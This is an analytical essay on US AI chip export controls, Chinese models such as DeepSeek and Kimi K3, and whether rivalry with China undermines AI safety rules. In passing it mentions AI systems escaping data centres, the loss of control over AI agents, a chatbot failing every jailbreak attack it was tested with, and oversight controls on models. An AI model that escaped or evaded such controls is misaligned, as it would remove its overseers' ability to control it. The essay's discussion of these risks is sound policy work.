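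Early in 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data-centre computing chips in China. Its forecast of $130 billion in November also excluded those sales, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia has therefore grown enormously without relying on the Chinese market, which supports Kahn's view that the company and the controls could both survive DeepSeek.

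The other way around the controls was to rent chips from a foreign data centre. A Chinese company can train a model on a GPU without owning it or having it in China. Renting remained possible even though BIS had required licences since 2023 for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

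A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters.
- Suppliers also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
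- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is gone for good.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 or H800 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have been well over the limit. Its work on R1 used 512 H800s and would have been allowed, so developers could still do valuable work on an existing model without exceeding the limit.

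The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), his departure had increased concern that China could access Nvidia's chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. Brookings had pointed out the same loophole in January 2025.

### Kimi K3

In December 2025 Fortune published an opinion piece by Rakesh Kumar, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, who wanted the US to abandon the controls. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argued that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper, and that China could save money in other ways, through better software, cheaper engineering and a rapidly growing power supply. He wrote that the controls had "barely slowed China down", while losing the US a huge market and giving China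 a reason to build its own chip industry. In January Kahn had argued that the controls still had some benefit, but he had not addressed these drawbacks, so his argument does not show that the controls are worth having.

Seven months later, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date. Gordon (2026) reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5, then perhaps the most powerful model available to the public, and that one independent ranking put K3 first. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to get this close for another six months. Nvidia's shares were down 1.2% by the following afternoon, a small drop compared with January 2025.

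K3 is better evidence against the controls than R1 was. Moonshot released it almost three years after the US banned the H800, so the weak early rules do little to explain its performance. CSIS had predicted that the controls would have their greatest effect in the years after R1, yet the best Chinese model was closer to the American ones than experts expected.

However, K3's performance does not show how many chips Moonshot needed or where they were. If the company used smuggled GPUs, or rented them abroad before the November rule, K3 would be evidence that the controls had gaps and that advanced chips still mattered. American security agencies have also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which chip controls cannot prevent. K3's size does not fit Kumar's suggestion that future models might need fewer chips.

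One excellent model also does not refute Kahn's claim that the controls might slow China in using AI widely. Widespread use depends on how much computing power is left for inference once the model exists, and the American advantage there is still large. By November 2026, expectations had shifted back towards a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and blamed the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

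## Does rivalry with China weaken AI safety rules?

The rivalry that led the US to restrict chip sales also affects how it regulates its own companies. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety information to the government. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", thought R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order. He said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This is the race argument: the US should avoid strict AI rules because they would let China pull ahead.

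### What Kahn reported from Davos and Paris

In his Davos newsletter of January 2025, Kahn reported a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, that the main source of catastrophic risk is giving AI systems agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on their own. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, largely agreed but thought it was too late to avoid giving AI agency. Both called for international controls. Kahn discussed their warnings alongside Trump's repeal of Biden's order a few days earlier, which was a step in the opposite direction.

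In February Kahn described how the AI Action Summit in Paris had sidelined safety, and quoted Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Other accounts support Kahn's. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that companies and researchers had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* attributes some of the new mood to DeepSeek, whose success had drawn attention to geopolitical competition. Tech Policy Press's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, however, welcomes the neglect of risks it considers far-fetched.

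In these articles Kahn mostly reported other people's views and said little himself about the race argument. His "fork in the road" headline on the Paris summit implies that governments still had a choice. He came closest to taking a position in his qualified support for the chip controls, which has no bearing on whether American companies need lighter rules. His report from Davos a year later, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), does not discuss China or regulation, although US-China rivalry was a prominent theme of the meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026).

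### The race argument

Others made the argument openly. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told the new president "America Must Win the AI War" in a full-page Washington Post advertisement, which linked to a letter with a five-point plan. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, that his main target there was European regulation. He has connected safety to competition with China elsewhere. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, quote his worry that if the US paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

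The argument needs three premises:

1. Safety rules slow American companies appreciably.
2. China would not slow down too.
3. Falling behind China would be worse than the added risk from weaker rules.

Sacks's remark about Biden's order contains the first two. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stated the last one when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) The argument is strongest if AI will soon be powerful enough to decide wars or speed up its own development, because even a short lead could matter enormously. Many people who worry about AI safety expect AI to become that powerful soon, so they can't easily dismiss the argument.

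### How much do safety rules slow companies?

The blogger Scott Alexander quantified this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He looked at the two most discussed state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and at a proposed federal law. They mainly require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

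Two non-profits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year by Alexander's estimate. He assumed OpenAI would need $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. On those figures, if the US could train a model ten times bigger than China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times bigger with them.

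It is easier to judge this as time. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each percentage gain in computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2% loss costs:

log₁₀(1.02) × 1 to 2 years ≈ 0.0086 × 365 to 730 days ≈ 3 to 6 days

If he underestimated the burden by a factor of ten, the loss would be one to two months.

This estimate is weak because it treats delay as a percentage of cost. If a government holds back a model for a month, the developer loses that month however much money it has. The US government has since done this. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, and worked with the company on security before they became available again.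 Hassabis had said in January that China was only months behind, so a few long reviews could use up much of the American lead in released models. They would reduce the research lead less, because a company can usually keep working with a model it may not yet sell.

Alexander conceded that other kinds of rules could slow the US more. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires any institution that uses AI in its decisions to assess the effects every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Schools, hospitals and small businesses may decide not to use AI at all rather than meet these requirements. China hopes to win by putting AI to use across its economy, so American rules of this kind could help it most. But people usually make the race argument against safety rules for the biggest developers, which slow the US least.

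Some safety rules may even protect the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they secure the weights of unreleased models, and measures that make it hard for an AI system to break out of a data centre also make it hard for spies to get in. Alexander thought that selling China advanced chips would shrink the lead far more than any safety law, and he accused Sacks of opposing safety rules because of China while working to loosen the chip controls. This inconsistency suggests that some supporters of the China argument have other reasons for disliking regulation, though it does not make the argument false. Transformer gives examples of companies using the argument for their own ends, such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for a website warning that an earlier California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

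### Would China slow down too?

DeepSeek had already made safety promises when it released R1. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find severe dangers ("red-teaming"), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for security. Some of the wording matches the Seoul Commitments exactly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had signed those in May 2024, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to do so.

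The two documents differ most on red lines, which are levels of danger that a company's models must not reach. Companies that sign the Seoul Commitments agree to define their red lines and to say what they will do if a model reaches one. The Chinese commitments put much less weight on red lines, so a company could keep all its promises without ever stopping work on a dangerous model. Both sets are voluntary. DeepSeek's signature did not make its products safe, since its chatbot still failed against all 50 of the attacks that Kahn reported.

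Still, the promises may matter more than an ordinary industry pledge. The think tank that announced them belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that organised them. Singer noted that the alliance's earlier recommendations had formed the basis of Chinese regulations on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. China also signed the declaration on responsible AI at the Paris summit, along with more than 60 other countries, while the US refused.

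Transformer questions whether China is in the same race. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of thinking. The government has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models without such a project. A government can also be uninterested in AGI but unwilling to restrain companies that help its economy.

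China might also slow down because its developers learn from American ones. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but the release itself proved that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. Distillation also requires an existing model to copy. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to imitate. But Chinese companies also do original research, so they would probably slow down less than the Americans, and the gap would shrink somewhat.

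Nobody has tested whether China would agree to a joint slowdown. Most campaigners for a pause want a mutual one, enforced by a treaty. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for such cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. American talk of a race can also weaken the position of Chinese people who favour caution. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

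### Is falling behind worse than the added risk?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is worth having but does not last. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but competition in AI has no comparable endpoint. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

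Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson's argument. If an AI system could design a better successor, which then designed a better one, the first country to reach that point might never lose its lead. They reply that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks, so competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Even if they are right in the long run, one country could still have a decisive advantage for a year or two.

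How much this matters depends on how close such systems are, and the experts in Kahn's 2026 report from Davos disagreed widely about that. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thought language models would never reach it. If LeCun is right, a few months' lead in language models would not decide the race to AGI.

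Even if Amodei is right, the premise does not follow. The comparison should be between what a rule changes on each side:

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm of catastrophe

against

increase in the chance of falling behind × harm of falling behind

A rule that delays the US by a few days can hardly change who leads, so it would be worth having even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly. A long pause by the US alone is much harder to justify this way. If people lose control of an AI agent, as Bengio warns could happen, it may make little difference which country built it. Arbel and Tokson add that racing itself creates danger, since companies test less and a country that expects to lose might attack first.

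### What the US does now

The US has moved back towards oversight without giving up the race. Two weeks after Kahn's article of 19 May 2026 on the White House's changing position, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle, although Biden's order had been compulsory. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in August the White House discussed a model evaluation framework with the leading companies but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers.

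On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord calls for four layers of oversight: technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board supervision. No law enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", but it mentions possible "laws or regulations" later. Amodei called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

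The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the White House on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

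The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no set date to finish, and the accord imposes no legal penalty on a company that misses a deadline.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the government body that agreed these dates with the companies, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). So the same officials are responsible for winning the race and for overseeing the companies in it. Rivalry has not prevented oversight, but it may help explain why so much of it is voluntary. Lobbying and Trump's general dislike of regulation are other likely reasons. The government was much stricter in June,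 when it used export controls, its main tool against Chinese AI, to hold back two of the best American models.
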